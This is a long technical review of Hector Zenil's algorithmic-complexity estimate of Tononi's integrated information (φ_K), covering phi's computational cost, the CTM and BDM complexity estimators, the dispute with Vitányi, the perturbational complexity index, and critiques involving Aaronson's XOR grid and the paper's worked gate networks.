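# Hector Zenil's algorithmic approach to integrated information and consciousness

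## Tononi's phi, its cost, and how algorithmic complexity is estimated

Integrated Information Theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first proposed in 2004. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical to integrated information, meaning the information that a physical system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. Tononi and colleagues measure it with a number called phi (φ), which can in principle be calculated for anything whose elements act on one another, from a photodiode to a brain. In practice, exact values can be computed only for very small systems.

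Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, works on algorithmic complexity, which measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019), Zenil, Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Narsis Kiani and Jesper Tegnér proposed φ_K, an estimate of phi based on this measure.

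It is not obvious that a measure of program length can stand in for phi, because phi concerns what happens to a system when it is cut, while program length is a property of a description. The two are also hard to obtain for different reasons. An exact calculation of phi is possible but takes impractically long, whereas no computer can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, though upper bounds are easy to find.

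### What phi measures

IIT treats a system as a set of nodes, each either on or off. A rule determines each node's next state from the current states of the nodes that feed into it. To map the causal structure, an investigator puts the system into every possible state and records which state follows. IIT counts all starting states as equally likely, even those the system would rarely reach by itself, because the aim is to capture how the nodes can affect each other.

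The current state of some of the system's nodes limits which states the system could have been in one step earlier and which it can be in one step later. The two resulting probability distributions are the cause repertoire and the effect repertoire. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) work through a system of three logic gates in *PyPhi*, a paper on the reference software for IIT. Node A turns on if B or C was on, B turns on if A and C were both on, and C turns on if exactly one of A and B was on. In the current state, A is on and the other two are off. At least one of B and C must have been on one step ago, so the cause repertoire of A gives probability zero to the two past states in which both were off. In the next state, A and B are certain to be off and C is certain to be on.

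The next step tests how far the nodes do this together. Cutting a connection means feeding random noise into its receiving end. If noise replaces everything B receives, B turns on a quarter of the time, since it needs both of its inputs on. The effect repertoire, which put all the probability on the state 001 (A off, B off, C on) before the cut, now puts three quarters there and one quarter on 011.

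*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented IIT 3.0, which compares two such distributions by the earth mover's distance. The name comes from picturing each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work (amount times distance carried) needed to turn one heap into the other. The distance between two states is the number of nodes in which they differ. In the example, a quarter of the probability moves by one node, so the distance between the distributions is 1/4. No other way of dividing the three nodes changes this repertoire less, so the cut is its minimum information partition (MIP), and the integrated information of the three nodes' joint effect is 1/4.

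The calculation of phi repeats this for every group of nodes, on both the cause and effect sides, and combines the results into one causal structure. It then cuts the system itself, blocking all the connections from one part to the rest, and measures how much the structure changes. Phi is the smallest change that any such cut produces. For the three gates, that cut severs the connections from A and B to C, and phi is 1.92.

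IIT takes the minimum so that a system that can be split without changing anything counts as two systems, however strongly the nodes within each part interact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of a digital camera. Its photodiodes record a detailed image, but none of them affects any other, so separating them changes nothing and the phi of the whole array is zero.

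An older version of phi is easier to follow with pencil and paper. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, defined phi as the information that a system generates beyond what its parts generate independently. For two nodes, a simple form of this takes the information that the system's present state gives about its past state and subtracts the same quantity for each node alone. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* calls this form "whole-minus-sum". The information is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities.

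If two binary nodes copy each other, their present state leaves only one of four equally likely past states, which gives 2 bits of information about the past. After a cut between them, node A's present state doesn't help determine A's own past, because A was copying B, and the same holds for B. If each node instead copies only itself, the present state again leaves one past state out of four, but each node's present state is enough to determine its own past.

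| System | Whole | Node A alone | Node B alone | Lost when cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes copy each other | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Nodes copy themselves | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Someone who measured only how predictable the two systems are would find no difference between them.

The figure of 2 bits depends on the version of the measure. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) compares several versions on two subsystems that swap states, and some give about twice the value of another. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) applies IIT's current measure to the same pair of systems with noisy copying. When each copy is right three times in four, the nodes that copy each other score 0.658 and the self-copying nodes score zero. If copies are right with probability η, the paper's formula for the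 score is min{2η² log₂(2η), −2 log₂ η}. This falls to zero at η = 1, so the noiseless pair, which has 2 bits in the table above, would score zero. Success with a shortcut to one version of phi therefore does not carry over to the others.

### Why phi is expensive

Finding the least damaging cut means trying them all. Each of n nodes can go on either side of a cut, which gives 2^n arrangements. Swapping the sides gives the same cut, and an arrangement that leaves one side empty doesn't count, so there are 2^(n−1) − 1 two-way cuts. That is 1 cut for 2 nodes, 511 for 10 and 524,287 for 20. Mayner and colleagues block the connections in one direction at a time, which roughly doubles the number.

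The search for the MIP can sometimes be shortened or skipped. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) use submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns, to avoid an exhaustive search for measures that have this property. No search is needed if some part of a network sends signals to the rest but receives none back, because a one-way cut in the unused direction removes nothing and phi is therefore zero. The PyPhi software rules out such networks before it starts searching.

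But the system cuts account for only a small part of the computation. The numbers of states, subsystems, groups of nodes and ways of dividing those groups also grow as nodes are added, and the time needed to compute even a single earth mover's distance grows exponentially. Mayner and colleagues give the full algorithm's running time as O(n·53^n), so each added node can multiply the work by more than 53. Going from 10 nodes to 20 raises the number of cuts about a thousandfold, but raises this bound by a factor of about 3.5 × 10^17.

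The running times they report grow more slowly than the bound but are still prohibitively long. On 32 processor cores, computing phi took about 1 second for a ring of three noisy gates, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. An approximation that tries only the cuts isolating a single node reduced the seven-node time to about 38 minutes, but it gives only an upper bound on phi. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 nodes.

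### Program length and how to estimate it

An IIT analysis starts from a table with one row for every state of the system and one column for every node. If the gates have no noise, the table can be read as a string of zeros and ones, and algorithmic complexity applies to any such string. The string has 24 digits for three nodes and 10,240 for ten.

The algorithmic complexity K(x) of a string x, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. A million zeros have a low K, since a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them.

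Program length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Under the invariance theorem, the values of K for any two such machines differ by at most a constant c, the length of a program that translates between them, and c is the same for all strings. A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a million-bit string, but it could make up most of K for the 24-bit three-gate table.

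There is also no program that computes K for every string. Vitányi gives a proof by contradiction in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (2020). Suppose such a program existed. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is at least a million. Storing the number one million takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the code took 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print.

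One can compute an upper bound on K(x) by running every program up to a little beyond the length of x for some number of steps, then taking the length of the shortest one that has printed x. Allowing more steps never raises the bound, and it eventually reaches K(x). But Vitányi shows that nobody can tell in general when it has done so, since a shorter program that prints x may still be running.

Most researchers estimate K with a file compressor. The compressed file and the decompressor together reproduce the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, object that popular compressors detect repetition and little else. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compressor can hardly shorten them. Compressors also do badly on short strings. Zenil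 (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, puts the threshold at about 1,000 bits, and the table of a three-node system is far shorter than that.

Zenil's alternative for short strings is the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), which rests on a theorem by Leonid Levin that links complexity to frequency. In this theorem, m(x) is the probability that a universal machine outputs x when its program is random bits. A short program is much more likely to turn up by chance than a long one, so strings with short programs appear often. By the coding theorem, K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1), where O(1) is a bounded error.

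In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) applied the theorem by building a table of how often small Turing machines output each string. They covered all 26,559,922,791,424 machines with five states and two symbols, using symmetries to avoid running most of them. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors. Because some machines never halt, the researchers stopped each run after 500 steps. This cutoff misses machines that halt later, including at least one that is known to halt only after 47,176,870 steps. It probably misses very few, since only 50 machines in a large sample halted between step 500 and step 5,000. The machines that halted produced 99,608 different strings, including all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits.

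In the table, the string 0000 has a frequency of 0.0040981 among all outputs, so its estimated complexity is −log₂(0.0040981), or 7.93 bits. The string 0001 is slightly rarer, at 0.00343136, and gets 8.19 bits. Both estimates exceed the strings' four-bit length, so the ranking of strings is a better guide to their complexity than the absolute values.

For objects too long for the table, Zenil and colleagues use the Block Decomposition Method (BDM). They divide the object into blocks, look up the CTM value of each distinct block, add log₂ of the number of its copies, and sum the results. For example, in the 16-bit string 0000 0000 0000 0001, the block 0000 occurs three times and contributes 7.93 + log₂ 3 = 9.52 bits, while 0001 occurs once and contributes 8.19, for a total of 17.70 bits. Sixteen zeros would total 7.93 + log₂ 4 = 9.93 bits. Zenil and colleagues prove that K lies below BDM plus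 certain error terms, and that when CTM provides no additional information, BDM behaves like Shannon entropy, the standard statistical measure of how varied the blocks are.

The sum does not account for how the blocks relate to each other, so moving 0001 to the front of the string, or reordering whole blocks in any other way, does not change its BDM. Overlapping blocks would restore some sensitivity to order, but they inflate the total. Zenil and colleagues give the example of an 18-bit string that alternates 0 and 1, read through a sliding window of 12 bits. This produces two distinct blocks, one beginning with 0 and the other with 1, each with an estimated complexity of 26.99 bits. The string's BDM is 57.57 bits, more than three times its length.

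The two blocks are each other's negatives, and a very short program turns one into the other, yet the sum counts each block's full estimated complexity. In *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, including Zenil, (2026) call this a structural limitation of the method. They propose BDM 2.0, which describes one block in terms of another where that is shorter. They prove that finding the best such description is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact solutions for large objects, and they offer a roadmap for an implementation but no finished one so far. The limitation is a problem for a stand-in for phi, because phi is supposed to measure relations between parts.

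### The dispute over CTM and BDM

Vitányi, a computer scientist in Amsterdam and co-author of a standard textbook on the subject, thinks that CTM misuses the coding theorem. The theorem holds only up to a constant, the O(1) term, which the papers on CTM mention and then ignore. In the proof, this constant includes the description of a complicated decoding machine, which Vitányi estimates at much more than 100 bits. By his account, the complexities that CTM reports are below about 20 bits, so the constant is probably much larger than they are. The 2014 tables contain values above 37 bits, so his figure of 20 is too low, but 37 is still well short of 100.

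Vitányi's other complaint is about the machines, because the invariance theorem requires a universal machine that is also optimal, meaning that its K exceeds that of any other machine by at most a constant. A machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice can still compute everything, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant limits how far its K exceeds that of an optimal machine. He calls the approach "only suggestive and cannot be proved correct".

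Zenil replied within weeks. Much of the reply criticises the alternatives, arguing that a compressor has a hidden constant too and that someone who counts repetitions has given up on algorithmic complexity. The point about compressors is fair, but it doesn't make the constant in CTM any smaller. Zenil's case for CTM itself is empirical. Turing machines, cellular automata and Post tag systems (a kind of string-rewriting system) are very different models of computation, yet they rank short strings in much the same order, most reliably the simplest ones. In Zenil's view, machines like the one that needs its program twice are contrived, and natural choices seem to agree. CTM values also rise with the number of instructions in the smallest machine that prints a string, from 2.5 bits for one instruction to 37.6 bits for ten. But this last test compares a family of small machines with itself, so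 it can't show how far either figure is from K.

The two are closer on what has been proved than their tone suggests. Zenil lists things that CTM and BDM do not establish, including that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control and that the ranking is robust. They still dispute whether agreement among several natural models is good enough to work with. It seems to be good enough for sorting short strings from simple to random-looking, which no compressor does at all well.

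Estimating phi by perturbation requires more than ranking strings by complexity, because it uses the difference between an object's CTM or BDM values before and after a change. An error that was the same for every string would cancel in the subtraction, but the coding theorem guarantees only that the error stays within a bound, and it may vary from one string to the next. In the 2014 table, the values for 0000 and 0001 differ by about a quarter of a bit. Several models of computation agree on the ranking, which is a reason to believe that 0000 is simpler but weak evidence about the size of the difference.

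## 2013 to 2019: the argument that integrated systems are compressible

### Compressing the brain's response

Researchers had used compression to study consciousness before Zenil did. Casali, Tononi and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a measure for telling whether a person is conscious. PCI does not require the patient to respond, unlike doctors' usual method, which fails for people who are aware but cannot move.

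A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse to one patch of cortex, and 60 electrodes record the electrical activity for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers average the recordings over many pulses to work out which places in the cortex reacted and when. They write this as a table of ones and zeros and compress it with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which exploits repeated patterns. They correct the result for the table's entropy, which depends on the proportion of ones.

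The index is low if the pulse affects only a small area. It is also low if the pulse sets off the same reaction everywhere, because the table is then full of repeats. It is high only if many areas react in different ways. In one volunteer the index was 0.51 awake and 0.21 in non-REM sleep, when people dream least. A stronger pulse during sleep spread across much of the cortex, but the activity was so uniform that the index reached only 0.23.

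The study used 208 recordings from 52 people.

| Group | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 of the same 32 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

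The healthy volunteers' waking and unconscious values are far apart, but among the patients, the highest value in the vegetative state is only 0.01 below the lowest in the minimally conscious state. Casali and colleagues asked for tests on larger samples. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) describes one such test, on 24 new patients. The index exceeded a previously validated cutoff in 11 of the 12 minimally conscious patients, but also in 4 of the 11 who showed no sign of awareness. Those four may be conscious but unable to show it, or the index may be wrong about them, and there is no way to tell which from their behaviour.

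Measuring PCI is also laborious. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) strongly recommend tracking the coil's position in real time, and they say a clean signal typically takes more than 100 pulses. Tracking is essential in patients with brain lesions, because a pulse to badly damaged tissue may produce no response. These demands make PCI more suitable for specialised centres than for ordinary wards.

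Zenil and his co-authors argue that integrated systems are easy to compress, whereas a high PCI means that the brain's response is hard to compress. Both claims can be true, because a short rule can produce complicated behaviour, and PCI is calculated by compressing the behaviour. But *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* presents PCI as an earlier attempt to approximate phi with a weaker compression tool. A stronger tool would not make PCI a measure of how compressible a system is, because PCI rises as the response becomes harder to compress.

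### A kind of integration that no program can achieve

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Is Consciousness Computable?*, used compression to redefine integration. They describe an artificial nose that recognises a million smells by looking each one up in a database. It would react to chocolate in the same way if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries. But a person's memory of smelling chocolate is connected to so many other memories that no surgeon could remove it alone. They compare this to a file compressed as far as possible, where damage to the first bit can corrupt everything, whereas in an ordinary file it affects only that bit.

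To make this precise, they consider an encoding m that turns each stimulus z into a brain state m(z) without losing information. They write C(x) for the algorithmic complexity of x, and C(x | y) for its value when the program also receives y. The encoding is "integrating" if, for any other stimulus z′,

C(m(z′) | m(z)) ≥ C(m(z′)) − C(z′ | z).

When z and z′ are nearly identical, the last term is tiny. The brain state for one stimulus is then almost no help in constructing the brain state for the other.

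They prove that no computable function meets this condition. Take a random string z of a million bits, and let z′ be the same string with its first bit flipped. If m is computable, a short program can construct m(z′) from m(z). It encodes one string after another until it finds the one that gives m(z), flips the first bit of that string, and encodes the result. The program's length does not depend on the length of z, but under the definition it would have to be about a million bits.

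Maguire and colleagues conclude that either consciousness is not truly unified or computation cannot model it. Their conclusion depends on measuring difficulty by program length, which ignores running time. The search in the proof may go through 2^1,000,000 strings, which no surgeon or computer could do. A modern cipher is an ordinary program, even though changing one bit of the message scrambles its whole output. Maguire and colleagues also offer a weaker reading, in which people call a system conscious when they cannot break its behaviour down into parts, and this does not require an uncomputable process in the brain. The theorem also does not apply to Tononi's phi, which is slow to compute but computable.

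### Why a mind cannot be a lookup table

Zenil's own argument first appeared in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, a survey of computation and cognition. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015) begin with the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its side of a written conversation from a person's. They call the test trivial in principle. People can understand only finitely many sentences of limited length, so a machine could pass by looking up its replies in a table that lists a suitable answer to each sentence.

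A judge might ask, "Do you remember what my first question was?" To handle this, the table needs an entry for every possible conversation so far, not just for every sentence. Its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, although most of these sequences are nonsense. Gauvrit and colleagues also consider sentences without a length limit, such as "the meaning of the meaning of meaning" and so on. No finite table could cover all of these, though a person might still draw some sense from them.

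People pass the test with a brain that fits in a skull, so the brain cannot be using such a table. It must produce the answers from something much smaller, a process Gauvrit and colleagues identify with compression and decompression. They use this to reinterpret John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. They think Searle is right about colossal tables, but that programs are not all alike once space and time are limited, and that a machine that worked by compression would escape his objection.

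The step from "not a table" to "compressed" is sound, because anything small that gives the same answers as an enormous table is a compressed form of it. But this only shows that passing the Turing test in a limited space requires compression, not that consciousness does, since a dog or a newborn baby may be conscious and would fail the test.

Their experimental evidence has the same gap. It comes from a study based on the game Simon, in which players repeat growing sequences of colours. The algorithmic complexity of a sequence predicted correct recall better than its length did, and when players made mistakes, the sequences they produced were on average simpler than the originals. Gauvrit and colleagues take this as a sign that working memory compresses what it stores, but the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious processing.

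In *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Fagan (2026) expresses the same contrast as a formula, defining "operational consciousness" as the amount of successful output over a period divided by the stored information needed to produce it. If the table must cover ever longer conversations, its score falls towards zero, while a compact program's does not. This follows from dividing by size. A pocket calculator could also reach any score, however high, if it ran for long enough.

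### From files to integrated information

Gauvrit and colleagues connect compression to IIT by imagining two files, each with a compressed copy. The first file is incompressible, so its copy is effectively the same file, and a change to a bit in one can be matched by the same change in the other. The second file contains regularities that the compressor exploited, so changing one of its bits may require changing the copy in a place with no obvious relation to that bit. They conclude that incompressible files have little integrated information and compressible files have more.

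This conclusion conflicts with the argument by Maguire and colleagues, which Gauvrit and colleagues cite as similar. A file compressed as far as possible is incompressible, so by the rule of Gauvrit and colleagues it has little integrated information, but Maguire and colleagues use such a file as their model of high integration. The bits of a stored file don't act on one another, just as a camera's photodiodes don't, so phi would be zero for both files. The example shows that some parts of a file can carry information about others, but phi measures whether parts of a system affect each other.

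They next apply the idea to the web. With a search engine, the web works as a kind of lookup table, because almost any short sentence is likely to appear somewhere in its pages (about 4.73 billion in January 2015). They see very little evidence that its contents are compressed, so they reject the idea that it is a "global mind". They make an exception for the wider Internet, where many protocols use compression. They propose that compression is necessary for minds and consciousness but clearly not sufficient, since a PNG image on a hard drive is also compressed.

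"Compression" has several meanings here. Working memory compresses its input, the second of the two files is compressible, and a PNG image is already compressed, so it is hard to compress further. Anyone who makes compression a condition for consciousness has to choose one of these meanings.

Giulio Ruffini, then at Starlab in Barcelona, argued in *Reality as simplicity* (2009) that the brain has access only to information, and that what people call reality consists of models the brain builds by looking for simplicity in that information. *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness* (2017) develops this into an account of structured experience and proposes to quantify consciousness from brain recordings. In Ruffini's account the brain does the compressing, whereas in the work that led to φ_K a researcher compresses a description of the system from outside, and the system need not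 model anything.

### Changing a file and changing its program

The 2019 paper replaces the two files with examples that a reader can run. The first is a list of 100 random letters. When Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues change two of the letters, the rest of the list stays the same. The second is a list of 100 e's, generated by the short program `Table["e",100]`. When they change two characters of the program to get `Table["a",500]`, the whole output changes. In their account, this sensitivity distinguishes an integrated object from a random one.

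Changing a letter of the random list also changes its shortest program, because that program is essentially an instruction to print the list. This makes the comparison fairer than if they had changed only the data in one case and the program in the other, as they seem to have done.

The changes are not comparable in size, though. By the paper's count, the program for the random list has 107 characters and the program for the e's has 12, so changing two characters alters about 2% of the first program and 17% of the second. The result also depends on which characters change. `Table["e",101]` differs from the original program by one character, and its output has only one extra letter.

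The paper also contains a fairer test, which changes the output in both cases and examines the effect on the shortest program. Replacing the third e with an a makes the program longer, because it must now specify the position and the new letter, which takes about 11 bits. Changing a letter of the random list leaves its program about as long as before. The group's research programme, Algorithmic Information Dynamics, uses this approach to study causes by measuring how changes to an object affect its estimated complexity.

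### Simple, random and structured objects

By this test, the list of 100 e's is much more sensitive than the random list, so it should count as more integrated. This fits the abstract of the 2019 paper, which links high integrated information to being more compressible. But the paper also states that objects of low algorithmic complexity have low integrated information, and the list of e's has very low algorithmic complexity.

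Sophistication is meant to reconcile the two statements. It refers to the amount of structure in an object, which is low for both very simple and random objects and high somewhere in between. Changes to a very simple object can only make it more random, and changes to a random object have almost no effect. In an object with more structure, some changes would move it towards randomness and others away from it. An integrated object would be more compressible than a random one, but less compressible than a list of e's.

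The idea is coherent, but the paper gives no formula for sophistication. It also has no series of examples, from simple through structured to random, to show a measure rising and then falling. One possible measure is how much the effects of different changes vary. In the list of e's, changing any position has the same effect, so the variation would be zero, which fits the idea. The researchers note that the effects are equal but do not build a measure on this. In 2015, Gauvrit and colleagues had cited another candidate, Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is based on how long a short program takes to produce its output. The 2019 paper does not calculate logical depth either, and φ_K has no term for sophistication.

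The example of π raises a further difficulty, because whether its digits count as integrated depends on the program chosen to calculate them. Certain formulas give a digit of π in some bases without the earlier digits, so an error in one digit does not affect the others. The researchers therefore call π "disintegrated" to the extent that such a formula represents it. Other programs calculate the digits in sequence, and an error in their working can spread.

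The paper also proposes a criterion for causal connection. Let M and M′ be descriptions of a system in two states, t steps apart. The states are causally related, according to the paper, if

|K(M) − K(M′)| ≤ log₂(t) + c,

where K is algorithmic complexity and c is a small constant. The reasoning is that one can describe the later state by giving the earlier state, the rule and the number of steps, and writing down t takes about log₂ t bits.

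However, the criterion compares only the lengths of two descriptions. A string of a thousand zeros and a string of a thousand alternating zeros and ones both have very short programs, so they satisfy it for a modest c even if they come from unrelated machines. Two separate series of a thousand coin flips will usually satisfy it too, because the shortest program for each is about a thousand bits long.

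The criterion can also miss a real cause. Suppose each of a thousand nodes turns on only if all the others are on. From a random starting state, all of them will almost certainly be off one step later. The complexity falls from about a thousand bits to a few, a far larger drop than the criterion allows, even though the first state completely determined the second. Networks of AND and OR gates, which are common examples in IIT, discard information this way.

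A better test would measure how much shorter the description of one state becomes when the other is given, which is K(M′) − K(M′ | M). This difference is near zero for the unrelated strings. However, the test would detect shared information, which can also come from a common cause.

### The conscious grid

One can check claims about compressibility and phi against systems whose phi is known. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described some such systems in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He was making a different point, that phi can be enormous in a system nobody would call conscious. His main example multiplies a list of n numbers by a Vandermonde matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is i^(j−1) modulo a prime p. Error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs use the same mathematics. For any division of the numbers into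 two groups, each group's new values depend as strongly as possible on the other's old values.

The version of phi that Aaronson used gave no definite value for this matrix, so he modified it slightly and obtained (n/2) log₂ p, half the information the system can hold. With n around 10^14, this would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He argued that circuits in which each output depends on only a few inputs can have a similar effect.

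The formula for the matrix fits on one line, so the system is algorithmically very simple, yet its phi is huge. This contradicts the 2019 paper's statement about simple objects, at least for this version of phi. The statement that highly random systems have low integrated information is also false for this version. If p is large enough, almost any matrix of random numbers has the same property under every division, and describing one takes about n² log₂ p bits.

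Tononi wrote a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson published with a reply in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi pointed out that Aaronson had not used IIT 3.0, but he accepted the conclusion and went further, writing that according to IIT even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. Aaronson puts the phi of such a grid at about √n for n gates, while the phi of the same gates in a line stays below a fixed limit however many there are. For a million gates, that is about 1,000 for the grid and a small number for the line. Yet one sentence is enough to describe the grid, the line, or a million unconnected gates, which have a phi of zero, so the complexity of the wiring gives almost no indication of which of the three has a high phi.

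Tononi defended the conscious grid by arguing that science often overturns common sense and that the question should be settled by facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this by the lack of lateral connections among the cerebellum's modules. Tononi also argued that seeing a blank wall is a rich experience of positions and distances, and that this experience must depend on something physical with the causal structure of a grid.

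Aaronson replied that a theory of consciousness has to agree with the clear cases, much as a thermometer has to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. He thought it inconsistent to accept as an established fact that the cerebellum is unconscious but dismiss as mere intuition that the grid is. He also asked why the experience of a rope doesn't support consciousness in a line if the experience of a wall supports it in a grid. The objection about the cerebellum is hard to answer because Tononi needs some prior judgements about what is unconscious to test IIT.

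Gauvrit and colleagues side cautiously with Tononi. They describe the concerns about IIT as "by no means devastating or final even if valid", and in a footnote on the exchange they call his answers acceptable, though not definitive. They do not discuss the grid of XOR gates, although Tononi's central answer was that it is conscious. The grid does not search for regularities in its input as a compressor does. Anyone who accepts Tononi's answer can therefore keep compression as a necessary condition for consciousness only in the sense that a conscious system has a short description. The line and the unconnected gates also have short descriptions.

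## 2019: how φ_K is computed and whether it is faster

To calculate φ_K, Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues keep nearly all of IIT 3.0, including the earth mover's distance and the comparison of causal structures before and after a cut, but they change how they obtain the probability distributions it uses. The calculation makes almost no use of the argument about compressible files.

Zenil and his colleagues begin with a perturbation test of a small network of logic gates, as in IIT. They look for regularities in each node's outputs and express them as short rules. A program then uses the rules to find the starting states that would turn a node on, and counts them to get the node's probability of being 0 or 1. Multiplying the probabilities of several nodes gives a distribution over their joint states. The rest of the calculation follows IIT 3.0.

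The computation never uses a CTM or BDM value. The eleven algorithms in the paper's appendix count states and measure distances between probability distributions, although its conclusion describes the method in terms of "a distance in an algorithmic complexity space". Any correct rule gives the same probabilities, regardless of its length. So if the program follows IIT 3.0 faithfully, its result is phi, and the complexity of the rules doesn't affect it.

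An earlier measure, Φ^C, does use compressibility to calculate its value. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) defines it by feeding one node of a network a random signal and then a constant one, and comparing how compressible the other nodes' responses are in the two cases.

### Multiplying the nodes' probabilities

The 2019 paper's first example is the familiar network of three gates, in which A is an OR gate, B an AND gate and C an XOR gate. Over the eight starting states, the next value is 0 in a quarter of cases for A, three quarters for B and half for C. (The paper's text swaps A's probabilities of 0 and 1, but its calculation uses the right ones.) The probability of the state 000 is then 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.09375.

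The network does not actually produce 000 that often. Exactly one of the eight starting states leads to it, which makes the true frequency 0.125. The other states differ too:

| Next state (A, B, C) | Product of the nodes' probabilities | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| 001 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| 010 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 011 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 100 | 9/32 | 8/32 |
| 101 | 9/32 | 8/32 |
| 110 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
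| 111 | 3/32 | 4/32 |

The states 010 and 011 never occur, because B turns on only if C was on, and in that case A turns on too. The product does not account for this, because it treats the nodes as if each had separate inputs.

IIT 3.0 uses the product by design. Oizumi and colleagues define the unconstrained distribution of future states by varying the inputs to each element separately. Mayner and colleagues explain that when a randomised node feeds several others, it must send each of them independent noise. Otherwise the shared noise would correlate the receiving nodes' outputs, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the correlation to the current state of the nodes under study.

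φ_K agrees exactly with IIT 3.0 for this distribution. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also state more broadly that φ_K and phi "lead to the same results". But neither their numerical results nor their appendices give a value of φ_K for any network, so the phi of 1.92 for these three gates can't be compared with a φ_K value.

The shortcut also differs less from PyPhi's method than the paper suggests. PyPhi already stores each node's probabilities separately instead of the full joint table, and if the user specifies how the nodes are connected, it skips influences that those connections rule out.

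### The "fractal" rule

The rules are easiest to see in the paper's seven-node network, where node 4 is an AND gate with inputs from nodes 1, 3, 5 and 7. The researchers number the network's 128 states from 0 to 127 by reading each state as a binary number. Node 1 counts for 1, node 2 for 2, node 3 for 4, and so on up to 64 for node 7.

Node 4 turns on only if all four of its inputs were on, and their values add up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. Nodes 2, 4 and 6 don't affect it, so any combination of 2, 8 and 32 can be added to 85. Node 4 therefore turns on after the states numbered 85, 87, 93, 95, 117, 119, 125 and 127, and no others.

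The program describes the remaining 120 positions with two lists. One contains the 15 sums of 1, 4, 16 and 64 that are less than 85, and the other the eight sums of 2, 8 and 32. Adding each number in one list to each number in the other gives all 120 positions. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call this repetition at several scales "fractal" and treat it as a property of the complex behaviour of the systems that IIT studies.

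The repetition comes from binary counting and sparse wiring. If node 4 had the same four inputs but a randomly chosen rule, its outputs would still repeat the same way, because the other three nodes would still not affect it. Seven nodes that each copied only themselves would show even more repetition, yet their phi would be zero. The repetition makes a node's behaviour easier to write down, but it does not indicate integration.

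The description does not stay short either, at least in the form the program uses. Each extra node that does not feed into node 4 doubles the list of sums. In a network of 40 nodes, the list would have 2^36 entries, about 69 billion. That list could be generated from 36 numbers, just as the original network's list can be generated from 2, 8 and 32.

### Questions instead of a table

The program's way of using these rules comes from Zenil's earlier "programmability test", which was inspired by the Turing test and puts questions to a physical system to find out what it can compute. An ordinary perturbation test sets a starting state and records the output. To compute φ_K, the program instead takes a pattern and checks whether the network can produce it and, if so, from which starting states.

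In the paper's nine-node example, node 8 is an OR gate with inputs from nodes 1, 3, 5 and 6, and node 9 is an AND gate with inputs from nodes 1, 3, 5 and 7. The query is whether both can be on. They can if nodes 1, 3, 5 and 7 were all on, because the AND gate needs all four and any one of nodes 1, 3 and 5 turns on the OR gate. Node 6 can have either value.

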